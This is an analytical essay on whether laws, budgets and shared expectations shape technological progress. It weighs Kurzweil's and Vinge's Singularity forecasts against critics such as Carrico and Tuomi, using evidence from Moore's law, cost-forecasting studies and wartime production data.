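# Do social norms, laws and politics shape technological progress, and what follows for forecasts of sudden change?

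## The claim and the forecasts it is aimed at

Science and technology studies (STS) is an academic field that examines how people make science and technology, and how their social setting shapes what they make. Its members come from sociology, history, philosophy and anthropology, and universities began to set up STS programmes in the 1960s and 1970s. The field arose partly as a criticism of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society largely adapts to it. Some historians questioned this view from the 1960s, in part because they thought it made the public passive about technical change. In the mid-1980s, sociologists extended the criticism to the design of particular machines. But the sociologist Judy Wajcman (2002), in *Addressing technological change*, found that theories of social change still treated technology in a mostly determinist way.

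The disagreement matters for forecasts of sudden transformation. Some forecasters expect a change as large as the industrial revolution to happen within years rather than generations, for example through AI that improves AI. They can predict the date from technical trends alone if technology develops independently of politics, but not if its pace depends on what people decide through their parliaments and budgets.

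Technological determinism combines two theories, which MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) separate in *Introductory essay*, the opening of a standard STS anthology. One is a theory of society, which holds that new technology changes how people live together. They grant that this is partly right. The historian Lynn White, for instance, traced feudalism to the stirrup, which let a mounted warrior strike hard without falling off and so gave rulers a reason to organise society around supporting such warriors. MacKenzie and Wajcman answer that the stirrup may have had this effect among the Franks but did not in Anglo-Saxon England, so other conditions must have mattered too.

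The other half is a theory of technology, which holds that technical change is an independent factor acting on society from outside. MacKenzie and Wajcman think this theory is mistaken. Their example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on the most advanced microchips doubles every year or two, which people often treat as something close to a law of nature. Forecasters who extend such a curve without asking what keeps it going are relying on this theory.

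### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of a sudden transformation its best-known form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) claimed that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent" machine, and that such machines would design all the later ones. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted the central passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth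 century. Nobody did, but his argument does not specify a date. It also does not mention firms, government ministries or laws.

Vinge adopted the argument, called the event the Singularity, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades. He accepted that it might never happen, since the brain might be far more powerful than most people thought and hardware progress might level off before machines caught up with it. But he argued that if it was possible, people could not prevent it. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that forbids the work only ensures that someone else gets there first.

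Vinge's determinism is odd because it rests partly on a premise about people. He called the Singularity an "inevitable consequence of the humans' natural competitiveness" together with what technology makes possible, so a critic who says only that society matters does not contradict him. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has since defended a form of determinism that also rests on competition.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil came closer to the pure version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which described technology as an evolutionary process in which the methods from one stage help build the next, so the pace of change keeps rising. He expected a new method to take over whenever an old one ran out, as he thought the shrinking of transistors would by 2019. He also offered equations for his estimate that the rate of progress doubles about every decade, which would give the twenty-first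 century some twenty thousand years of progress at the 2001 rate. Kurzweil knew that Randy Isaac, head of basic science at IBM, had explained Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals, but he favoured his own evolutionary explanation.

Around the time of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period of change so fast and far-reaching that it alters human existence irreversibly. He has repeatedly predicted that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029 and that the Singularity will come in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, interprets his law of accelerating returns as a claim that the Singularity is inevitable, not just likely.

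### Carrico's objection

Dale Carrico, a rhetorician at the University of California, Berkeley, spent much of August 2007 arguing with futurists on his blog, Amor Mundi. He called believers in the Singularity "Robot Cultists" and complained that they drew attention away from climate change and weapons proliferation. He was still arguing in November, when he answered the futurist Giulio Prisco in *Giulio Prisco's Defense of Superlative Nonsense* (2007). The tone is rough throughout, but *The Trouble With Technocentricity* (31 August 2007) contains an argument separable from the insults.

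Carrico first objects that people speak of "Technology" when there are only many particular technologies, and of "Development" or "Progress" when there are only many particular changes. Treating these as a single thing makes it easy to describe that thing as moving in a direction or gathering speed. He argues that change in science and technology consists of contested and collaborative work, and is never "an indifferent accumulation of logically useful inventions". This work includes invention, funding, regulation, publication, debate, testing, application, education, appropriation and distribution. Each of these efforts, he writes, is "deeply and unpredictably responsive" to the conditions around it, including rivalry, fashion, ambition and chance. A month earlier, in *Pragmatic Science, Not Priestly Science* (2007), he had even called every technological outcome to some degree accidental.

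Carrico then turns to people who present "accelerating development" as a neutral fact of contemporary life. In his view, this acceleration is often the growing volatility of market economies as relatively privileged people experience it. Policies that favour finance and cut social support benefit these people and make the volatility worse. He borrows from the critic Roland Barthes the idea that a myth makes a product of history look natural. He argues that talk of acceleration harms democracy because elites are best placed to pass off their own view as everyone's, and because it removes from politics a matter on which people should have a say. He wants more discussion of technology, and wants it treated as a political matter.

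Carrico's point about words is a sound argument. A trend in one technology does not establish a trend in technology as a whole, and anyone who moves from chips to "progress" needs to explain how the two connect. His list of activities is hard to dispute as a description. But he also writes that social and political conditions drive these changes "as much (and often more)" than the state of the art does, and he offers no way to measure their relative influence. He makes his claim about privilege through a rhetorical question, "How often is...?", which he doesn't answer.

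The post contains no data or case studies, such as a comparison between a country that regulated a technology and one that left it alone, or the history of a single invention from laboratory to market. Carrico's most damaging omission is the regularity of the trends that impressed Vinge and Kurzweil. If each step in making a chip depends on intrigue and luck, he needs to explain the long run of steady doublings. There may be a social explanation, but he does not give one. Even if privileged people like talk of acceleration, that would explain why they repeat it but would not show that it is false, because the number of components on a chip does not depend on who counts them.

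Carrico's later version of the claim, in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), is more careful in one respect. He concedes that some research programmes seem to be accelerating for now, while others slow, stall or vanish, but he denies that anyone can sensibly speak of an acceleration of technology in general. This narrower position is better, but it doesn't rule out the forecast of AI that improves AI, which needs acceleration in only a few fields. He responds to that forecast by mocking Moore's law as the futurists' "destiny engine", and he sees no more reason to expect a superintelligent AI from it any time soon than from a growing pile of abacuses. This reply rests on his opinion that the advocates of AI misunderstand intelligence, which is a judgement about what machines can do and doesn't depend on funding, regulation or education.

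### Rate, direction and adoption

Carrico's list combines activities that have quite different effects. "Society shapes technology" can mean that society affects the rate of progress, its direction (which technologies it produces) or adoption (who uses them and how soon). Any of these can be true without the others, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the rest.

The history of two chemical companies is a good example of politics influencing the direction of technological progress. I. G. Farben in Germany and Du Pont in the United States both adopted synthetic processes for making ammonia and wood alcohol, but only Farben went on to make gasoline from coal. MacKenzie and Wajcman, who take the case from the historian Thomas Hughes, attribute the difference mainly to the German state's wish to be independent of foreign raw materials in wartime. We can't tell from this case whether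 chemistry as a whole moved faster in one country than in the other.

MacKenzie and Wajcman use the Soviet Union as an example of how politics can affect the rate of innovation. In 1965 Soviet leaders tied factory managers' rewards more closely to profit but let central planners keep setting prices. The largest profits then came from old products, whose costs had fallen well below their official prices, so managers who introduced new products gave up those profits. Innovation slowed, though MacKenzie and Wajcman do not say by how much. Politics can also affect adoption, since a labour-saving machine has poorer prospects where officials want to create jobs. As late as 1784, admirers of the brocade loom in France praised it for employing twice as many workers as the plain-cloth loom, while the English were strongly committed to labour-saving machines.

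By 2013 Carrico did offer some cases, most of them about the adoption of technology and its results. Nuclear power was supposed to be too cheap to meter but turned out very expensive. Automation was supposed to bring leisure for everyone, but in his account the gains went to the top because collective bargaining and progressive taxation were too weak to spread them. These are fair points against people who promise mass prosperity, but they do little to show that reactors or automated factories would have arrived earlier or later under other politics.

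A forecast of sudden transformation depends on all three questions, though not equally. The rate of progress determines when the transformation would happen, and its direction determines whether people choose to build AI that can do AI research. Adoption matters a great deal for a claim that the whole economy will change within a few years. It matters much less for Good's intelligence explosion, which could in principle begin inside one laboratory that used its own machines to design the next ones, though even that laboratory would need money, equipment and permission to operate. Slow adoption can also eventually lower the rate of progress, because sales pay for research and engineers improve a device by learning how people use it.

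### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim is that different laws, budgets or political disputes would have changed the rate, direction or adoption of some technology. The strong claim is that this makes forecasts based on technical trends worthless. People who argue about the Singularity shift between the two claims, although the strong one goes much further.

The strong claim follows from the weak one only if three more things are true. First, the social influence must be large compared with the technical limits. Second, it must change during the forecast period, because a steady influence is already in the trend. Forty years of chip performance reflect what firms spent and what governments bought as well as what physics permitted, and the trend remains a fair guide as long as those continue roughly as before. Third, the changes must be hard to predict in total as well as one at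 a time. Insurers cannot tell which customers will die next year, but they can price life insurance because they can estimate how many will. Carrico applies the word "unpredictably" to each separate effort and does not show that it applies to their sum.

On this reading, a trend forecast still depends on the assumption that funding, competition and law will continue much as they have. Someone who calls the trend a law of evolution has no reason to state that assumption, let alone check it. This is a serious fault in Kurzweil's way of forecasting, and the weak claim is enough to show it.

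MacKenzie and Wajcman stop well short of the strong claim. They write that predictions of a technology's effects are often wrong, but that the difficulty of making them is no reason to stop. They also insist that the material world resists what people want from it. This is why they prefer "shaping" to the more popular "construction", as in the social construction of technology, the theory that rival groups with different problems and interests settle which design wins. Carrico is harder to place because he leans towards the strong claim in 2007, but his 2013 concession about particular research programmes brings him back towards the weak one.

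Neither claim implies that social influence slows technology down. MacKenzie and Wajcman give at least as much space to pressures that speed it up. Competing firms must keep innovating to survive, and war and the threat of war put the same pressure on states. MacKenzie and Wajcman think technical change feels compulsory largely because of this pressure from rivals, which people mistake for the logic of technology. Governments have also paid for things that the market would not yet have bought. The military supported semiconductor electronics when the devices were, on most commercial criteria, worse than the valves they later replaced. A forecaster of that period who looked only at commercial prospects would probably have expected the microchip later than it came.

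Accounting for social pressures could move a forecast of sudden transformation earlier as easily as later. The direction depends on which pressures are at work and whether governments can change them. Vinge assumed that rivalry would always defeat restraint, and he gave no historical cases for that either. Carrico listed rivalry and ambition among the forces behind technical change, but he did not consider that they might speed it up.

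## Where society enters the mathematics of accelerating progress

Kurzweil wrote his theory of accelerating progress as a short set of equations, so we can point to where budgets, laws and institutions would have an effect. The equations are in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). They describe computing, though he thought similar formulas held for other information-based technologies.

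### Kurzweil's equations

V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build them, and t is time. Kurzweil first assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c1·W

The constant c1 is the computing power that buyers get for their money from each unit of knowledge. He then assumes that the growth of knowledge is proportional to computing power, since engineers use today's computers to design the next ones:

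dW/dt = c2·V

Here dW/dt is the knowledge added per year, and c2 is the rate at which people turn computing power into new knowledge. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1·c2·W, so knowledge grows in proportion to how much already exists, like money at compound interest. The solution is W = W0·e^(c1·c2·t), where W0 is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

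Kurzweil's data did not have a constant doubling time. By his count, computing power per dollar took three years to double in the early 1900s, two years around mid-century and only one year by the time he wrote. He therefore added N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumed that these grow exponentially too:

N = c3·e^(c4·t)

dW/dt = c2·N·V

The constant c3 is the starting level of resources and c4 is their growth rate. Knowledge now follows W = W0·exp[(c1·c2·c3/c4)·e^(c4·t)], where W0 is a constant but no longer the starting value. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth because the growth rate rises exponentially.

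In this second model the growth rate of knowledge at any moment is c1·c2·N. Kurzweil's 2001 essay defines N as "Expenditures for computation", so it is the sum of many budgets. If people halve N, a doubling time of one year becomes two years. Kurzweil expected N to grow because people put more resources into computing as it becomes more cost-effective. But in his equation N depends only on the date, so a recession, a tax credit or a parliament's vote against a new laboratory cannot change it in the model.

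The constant c2 covers still more, because the speed at which people turn computing power into knowledge depends on how many engineers universities train, whether firms publish their results or keep them secret, what patents cover, and which experiments the law allows. Kurzweil represents all of these factors with a single fixed value. Even c1 depends partly on society, since taxes and tariffs affect what a computer costs.

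On Kurzweil's figures, the growth rate of computing power about doubled between the middle of the twentieth century and its end. If c1 and c2 had stayed constant, N would also have about doubled. But the economist William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), estimates that computers, software and office equipment rose from 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 to 2.3% in 2000. Capital is not annual spending, but a 23-fold rise in the share of a growing total is hard to reconcile with N only doubling. It seems that each unit of resources produced much less growth by 2000, and rising spending made up the difference. In that case, the curve would have bent downwards if people had stopped increasing their spending.

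### The Great Depression

Kurzweil did consider one large social disturbance, economic recession. He wrote that recessions, including the Great Depression, can be modelled as "a fairly weak cycle" on top of exponential growth, and that each time the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without them. He was describing the whole economy, which he thought the growth of technology was driving.

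His argument fits the Depression well. *The Facts of Economic Growth* shows American output per person growing at a steady rate of about 2% a year for nearly 150 years, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, with the Depression as an anomaly. The period since the 2008 financial crisis fits less well. Official figures collected in *U.S. Economic Growth* show output per person growing by 1.21% a year between 2007 and 2025, against 1.96% for the whole period from 1947. Eighteen years at the lower rate have left output per person about 12% below where the higher rate would have taken it, and it has not returned to that path.

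A return to trend also does not show that politics was irrelevant to the return. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, rejects the view, conventional for decades, that America's mobilisation for the Second World War laid the foundations for its postwar growth, on the grounds that the country mass-produced ships and aircraft under a mix of products and prices that never recurred. If Field is right, the war effort is a poor explanation of the recovery, though other policies might still have mattered.

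The Depression is also a test of only one kind of disturbance, a severe but temporary one. A lasting change in the conditions for research could have a very different effect, as a small calculation shows.

### An illustration with a changing rate

Suppose that knowledge grows with the square of what people already know:

dW/dt = a·W²

Kurzweil notes that this formula produces a mathematical singularity, a date at which W becomes infinite. He sets it aside because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. The formula is more extreme than his own, but it gives a definite date and includes the runaway feedback that forecasts of AI improving AI rely on. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not real-world estimates.

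The coefficient a stands for everything that affects how fast people turn old knowledge into new, including money, staff and legal permission. Dividing both sides of the equation by W² shows that the quantity 1/W falls by a each year. It starts at 1/W0, and W becomes infinite when 1/W reaches zero. If a is constant, this takes

T0 = 1/(a·W0)

years. Let T0 be 20 years.

Now let a shrink continuously at a rate k, so that after t years it is a·e^(−kt). By year T, the total fall in 1/W is a·(1 − e^(−kT))/k. W becomes infinite when this total equals 1/W0, which is the same as a·T0. Cancelling a leaves 1 − e^(−kT) = k·T0, and therefore

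T = −ln(1 − k·T0)/k

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a grows instead of shrinking, k is negative and the same formula applies.

| Change in a per year | Years until W becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| grows by 3% | 15.7 |
| grows by 1% | 18.2 |
| none | 20 |
| shrinks by 1% | 22.3 |
| shrinks by 2% | 25.5 |
| shrinks by 3% | 30.5 |
| shrinks by 4% | 40.2 |
| shrinks by 5% or more | never |

If the conditions for research decline by exactly 5% a year, the product k·T0 equals 1 and the formula has no solution. Knowledge then grows exponentially at 5% a year indefinitely. If the decline is 6% a year, knowledge levels off at six times its starting value. A modest but persistent decline therefore turns an explosion into steady growth or a plateau.

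If all research instead stops for one year and then resumes as before, 1/W stays constant for that year and the date moves from year 20 to year 21, assuming that nobody forgets anything during the halt or hurries afterwards to catch up. A one-year total ban therefore delays the outcome much less than a 3% annual decline that nobody would notice at first. The date depends on the sum of a over time, which a short interruption reduces only slightly. The Depression was a temporary shock, so it is weak evidence of what a permanent change of policy would do.

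The decline in a would also be hard to detect early. After five years, W would be 33% above its starting value if a stayed constant, 30% above it if a shrank by 3% a year, and 28% above it if a shrank by 5% a year. A forecaster with slightly noisy data could not tell these cases apart, even though W reaches infinity in year 20 in the first case and never reaches it in the last.

None of this shows that real societies change their research conditions by 3% a year, or in which direction. If success attracts money, as Kurzweil expects, *a* would tend to grow and the date would come sooner. The illustration is also exaggerated, since no real quantity becomes infinite. But anyone who derives a date from this kind of feedback is also forecasting *a*, and has to defend that forecast.

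### Smooth curves and steady support

One possible defence is that the historical record is smooth. Kurzweil wrote that each point on his curves represented "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and found it remarkable that such chaotic processes produced such predictable trends.

A smooth curve cannot show that progress is independent of society, because steady social support produces a smooth curve too. In Kurzweil's first model, the growth rate is constant whenever the product c1·c2 is constant, whether because of the technology itself or because budgets and laws followed a regular course. Nordhaus comes close to this point when he notes that three decades of extraordinary growth in computing took place "in a relatively stable industry, in the world's most stable country".

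Defenders of the trend reply that support was not steady. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson argued this in a recorded talk, Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009). He said Kurzweil's graph of the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy over a century seemed to show "absolutely no coupling to the economy". Companies came and went, he said, but the Depression, the recessions and both world wars had no meaningful effect on the curve.

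This argument is reasonable. If money and attention swung widely and the trend hardly changed, then either progress does not depend closely on them or someone else made up the loss each time. In either case, a forecaster should be more confident that the trend will continue through the next recession than if it had never faced a shock.

The record is less smooth than Jurvetson supposed. Nordhaus gathered price and performance data for 253 devices, from the abacus and mechanical calculators to modern computers, and found a sharp break around 1945. Performance for a given cost improved by roughly 3% a year before the break, about the pace of the economy as a whole, and by an average of 45% a year afterwards. Improvement slowed to 22% a year in the 1970s, for reasons he could not establish. These figures show no rapid growth in computing for the Depression to interrupt, so the fact that the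 curve continued through the 1930s is weak evidence of anything. Kurzweil's own data show faster prewar progress than Nordhaus's, with a doubling every three years, but Nordhaus warns that the early figures are crude, so they can't settle the matter in Jurvetson's favour either.

Nordhaus connects the break with the change from mechanical calculators to electronic computers, rather than with the war. We cannot tell from the timing alone whether engineers would have made that change in peacetime. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling fast, even allowing for new types of chip and cloud computing, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

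### How far cost trends predict

One technology's history is a small sample, so a better way to judge trend forecasts is to make many of them about the past and count the errors. In this method, called hindcasting, the forecaster fits a trend to the data up to, say, 1975 and compares the result with what happened next.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources, with between 10 and 39 years of data on each. They found that costs could be forecast, and that errors grew at a fairly regular rate as forecasts reached further ahead. For example, using data up to 2009, they forecast that solar electricity for homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11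 cents. The 2030 figure was nearly useless as a single number, though the forecast still clearly showed costs falling.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, improved on this by modelling the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by the technology's usual percentage plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the resulting cost, so shocks accumulate. The older approach fits a fixed line to the data and assumes that the cost returns to the line after a shock, as Kurzweil said the economy does. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts, especially over short periods. Most of the data series were too short for a firm statistical test between the two models, but the result counts somewhat against the idea that technologies return to a predetermined path.

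The simplest version of the model also implies that the expected squared forecast error grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second, which dominates in the long run, comes from not knowing the true rate of improvement. With five past changes, the typical error twenty years ahead is about nine times the error one year ahead. When Farmer and Lafond compared the model with more than 6,000 hindcasts, the actual squared errors were about twice as large as the simple version predicted, but the model fitted them well once it let part of each year's shock carry over into the next.

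This is impressive support for trend forecasting. The method uses no information about wars, subsidies, strikes or regulators. Some of the trends broke, and the errors include those breaks, but they were not large or common enough to make the forecasts worthless. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim about social influence.

Farmer and Lafond's choice of data limits what their test can show. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity. Its cost in the United States had generally risen by a factor of two or three, and Farmer and Lafond note that making power cleaner and safer had added to the price of both coal and nuclear energy. So they removed a technology for which public demands had plausibly changed the trend. They also chose the remaining 53 by looking at the whole record, which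 a forecaster in 1960 could not have done. The test therefore shows how well trends continue among technologies that turned out to improve, but not how often a promising technology fails to improve at all.

The results also do not transfer easily from products to countries. *Technological knowledge progress* found mixed evidence that similar laws held in 66 developing and emerging economies between 1995 and 2017.

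### Telling time from effort

A good forecasting record doesn't explain why the trends hold. Nagy and colleagues compared two laws that are opposite explanations. Under a general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year and depends only on the date. Under Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. If Wright's law is right, people can speed up or slow down progress by changing how much they produce.

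Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but only by a small margin, because production in almost every case had also grown exponentially. If the total produced grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as that total to the power −w, then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is a fixed percentage a year, just as Moore's law predicts. Nagy and colleagues say that telling the two laws apart would require more cases in which production did not grow exponentially than their database contained. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) ran into a similar problem. Its forecasts that used later production figures had errors highly correlated with those of forecasts from the cost trend alone.

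Research budgets raise the same problem. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains that a curve fitted only to production attributes savings from research to production. Analysts may be able to separate the two effects only where research spending and production volume changed differently over time.

The ideal data would therefore come from a period when effort rose and fell sharply, so that its effect could be separated from that of time. Something other than cost should also have caused the change in effort, because falling costs lead people to buy more. American arms production in the Second World War comes close, since orders depended mainly on battlefield needs and not on price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used it as a natural experiment. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example,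 began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had dropped steeply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling more or less throughout.

Lafond and colleagues assembled 152 monthly series on labour productivity, cost changes for more than 500 military products, and price indices for ten classes of contract. They attribute about half of the fall in costs to accumulated production and half to a time trend independent of it. The version published in the *Journal of Economic History*, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reports similar proportions. Some products responded strongly to experience and others much less. An earlier study of the B-17 bomber at Boeing's Seattle plant had found that productivity stopped growing when production was scaled down, but this result did not hold across the larger dataset.

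This is the best evidence here that a political decision can change the pace of technical improvement as well as its direction. A government that orders far more of a product can expect its cost to fall sooner. But the evidence concerns the cost of manufacturing trucks, ships and aircraft, most of which engineers already knew how to build, and spending may affect invention differently.

The half of the cost decline associated with time would not necessarily have happened anyway. In the statistics, "time" covers whatever lowered costs independently of how many units of that product had been made. Lafond and colleagues mention knowledge from other industries and general improvements in a country's economic institutions, and the second is plainly a social cause.

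## How shared expectations keep progress on schedule

Steady progress needs steady effort, and people in an industry may sustain that effort because they expect a certain pace and organise their work to meet it. The sociology of expectations studies how beliefs about future technology affect what people do now (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*). Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when investors have to keep funding it although nobody has shown that it is useful.

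### From promise to requirement

The Dutch scholars Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described the mechanism in 1998, using the example of membrane technology, which filters liquids and gases through thin sheets. Researchers first make a general promise, such as that membranes will replace older ways of separating chemicals. If funders and firms find the promise credible, they put it on their agendas and give it a budget. They turn it into specific requirements, such as a membrane of a certain durability by a certain year, and judge the researchers against them. Good results attract more money and larger promises. After poor results, people may wait, lower the target or leave.

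Competition strengthens the cycle. The engineers van Lente interviewed wanted to know what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding and how far companies in California had got. They worried more about missing out than about any particular problem membranes would solve. When a firm joined the field for this reason, other firms took its arrival as further evidence that the field mattered. One interviewee said membrane technology must be worth taking into account because someone from a university was writing its history.

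A firm doesn't have to believe the promise for this to work. It only has to believe that its competitors will act on it.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that technological trajectories, the economists' term for the long paths of improvement that some technologies follow, are partly self-fulfilling prophecies. Engineers and managers expect one line of development to continue, so they invest in it and neglect the alternatives, which then look worse because nobody has worked on them. Expectations can therefore influence the direction of progress as well as its rate. But people also have good reasons for some of their expectations, so to show that a prophecy fulfilled itself, we need some reason to think that progress would have been slower or taken a different direction if people had believed something else.

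### Moore's law as a timetable

Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, projected how many components a chip would need to carry for each component to cost the least. A simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it carried, so adding components made each one cheaper. But crowded chips were more likely to have a flaw, and the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) explains that beyond a critical size the cost per component rose sharply. The number that gave the lowest cost per component was about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965. He expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975, which meant doubling roughly every year, and wrote that this required no new fundamental research.

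In 1975 Moore compared his forecast with the results. Since 1959, chips had become about 20 times larger and components about 32 times denser, which together accounted for a 640-fold increase in components per chip. He attributed a further factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". He thought this source was nearly exhausted, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

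Moore tested his prediction in a way that favored it. Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, points out that the chip Moore used as his 1975 example stored 16,384 bits, but he plotted it at about 32,000 components and then did his calculations as if it had 64,000. Moore had also switched from counting components on the cheapest chip to counting them on the most complex one. Some of the law's apparent accuracy comes from changes like these.

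By then Moore was running Intel, which he had co-founded in 1968, and Intel could not keep to his forecast on its own because other companies made its materials and equipment. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore and his closest associates promoted the law for this reason, and that they created national and then international technology roadmaps to set the direction and pace of the whole industry. The American roadmaps of the 1990s led to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which listed the specifications each future generation of chips would need and the year it would need them.

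Suppliers needed such dates because a new generation of chips depends on many products being ready at the same time. A company that builds machines for printing circuits onto silicon has to start designing one years before a factory orders it, and the machine is of little use without the right chemicals, masks and test equipment from other companies. The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* (2015) that these organisations depended on each other but could not fully see each other's plans, so they needed a common target. The economist Kenneth Flamm similarly describes Moore's prediction as an informal, and later a formal, way of coordinating equipment makers, chip makers and their customers.

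A 1998 volume edited by Disco and van der Meulen describes how laboratories, manufacturers and governments used Moore's law as a target. Laboratories put in extra effort when a specification looked likely to be late. Manufacturers decided whether to develop a calculator or a compact disc player based on whether the chips it needed were expected to exist in time, and governments offered subsidies to firms in danger of missing the predicted value. Mody adds that even chief executives felt bound by the law, because they believed their collaborators and competitors were. Bits&Chips reports that Moore became more comfortable with the name "Moore's law" once the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

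This is good evidence that people planned by Moore's law, but weaker evidence that planning made chips improve faster. The most suggestive evidence that it did is that chip makers went from introducing a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years to about every two in the mid-1990s, soon after the first American roadmaps. A shared timetable could have caused this change, but so could the boom in personal computers and the growth of the internet, which happened in the same years.

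The roadmap also reflected engineers' progress at least as much as it guided it. Tuomi found that the 2001 edition defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months but based its near-term forecasts for microprocessors on a doubling every three years. Mollick (2006) likewise found that people credit the law with setting production goals, although its record fits its reputation poorly. If an industry revises its target whenever the work becomes harder, suppliers can use the target to plan when to be ready, but it cannot explain why the work was possible.

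The international roadmap ended in 2016. According to Wikipedia's article on Moore's law, the final edition stopped centring research plans on the law and proposed a "More than Moore" strategy, in which the needs of applications such as smartphones and AI would guide chip development. Progress continued without the old timetable, though Coyle and Hampton find that the cost of computation began falling more slowly in the mid-2010s. Technical trouble began before the industry gave up its common target. Between about 2005 and 2010, current leaking through ever smaller transistors ended one of the main benefits of shrinking them. The industry seems to have dropped the timetable largely because it could no longer keep to it, so we can't conclude that dropping it caused the slowdown.

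### Tuomi against Kurzweil

Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher then at a European Commission institute in Seville, argued that chips had never followed Moore's law in any of its common versions, and that their rapid improvement reflected special economic conditions. He and Kurzweil were on the programme of a 2003 Stanford conference, which Nanotechnology Now's *Technological Acceleration* advertised as a debate over whether acceleration is a hidden law of nature. Kurzweil replied to Tuomi with data on the cost per transistor and argued that special conditions are always present.

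Tuomi's simplest test was to count the transistors on Intel's microprocessors. He found that the number doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared in the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The growth was not one steady exponential. The popular claim of a doubling every 18 months fits even worse, since it implies nearly 1.5 billion transistors on a chip by 2000, whereas the Pentium 4 had 42 million.

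Over the whole period, though, Moore's 1975 forecast of a doubling every two years was fairly accurate. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its processors reached 42 million in 2000, which works out to a doubling about every 24 or 25 months. Growth was uneven. In 1997 the Pentium II had 7.5 million transistors, when doubling every two years would have given about 18 million, and Intel caught up mostly by putting memory on the same chip as the processor. Still, a forecaster in 1975 who used Moore's rate to predict the count in 2000 would have been right to within about a quarter.

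Tuomi was on weaker ground with prices. He took estimates for desktop computers, adjusted for quality, from the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues, and worked out how long prices took to halve. But he made an arithmetical mistake. He used the formula for how long a growing quantity takes to double, which gives too long a time for a falling one. (A price that falls by 50% a year halves in one year, but a quantity that grows by 50% a year takes 1.7 years to double.)

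| Period | Fall in price per year | Halving time according to Tuomi | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |

With the correct arithmetic, computer prices in the late 1990s fell faster than the 18-month rule Tuomi was trying to refute. The rate of decline also rose from period to period, as Kurzweil's theory predicts. Tuomi can still say that the data are poor. By another method, prices fell only 17% a year between 1995 and 2000, a halving time of 45 months. The decline in memory chip prices slowed, from 41% a year in the late 1970s to only 19% a year between 1986 and 1996.

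Kurzweil's choice of cost per transistor as a measure was reasonable, because cheaper computing matters more to his theory than the number of parts on a chip. In *The Singularity Is Near* he reported that the average price of a transistor had halved every 1.6 years. Computing did become cheaper at a roughly exponential rate over several decades, as he claimed. But Tuomi is right that there was no single constant rate, and that people quoted the 18-month figure for years without checking it.

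They disagreed more deeply about the special conditions. Tuomi wrote that the semiconductor industry had repeatedly run short of customers and that other industries' products had rescued it. The first were digital watches and calculators, followed by minicomputers and mainframes. The IBM PC and Microsoft's software arrived in the mid-1980s, when almost no chip maker could earn a profit, and the World Wide Web came a decade later. Meanwhile, investors kept financing factories whose cost had reached $2 billion by 2002.

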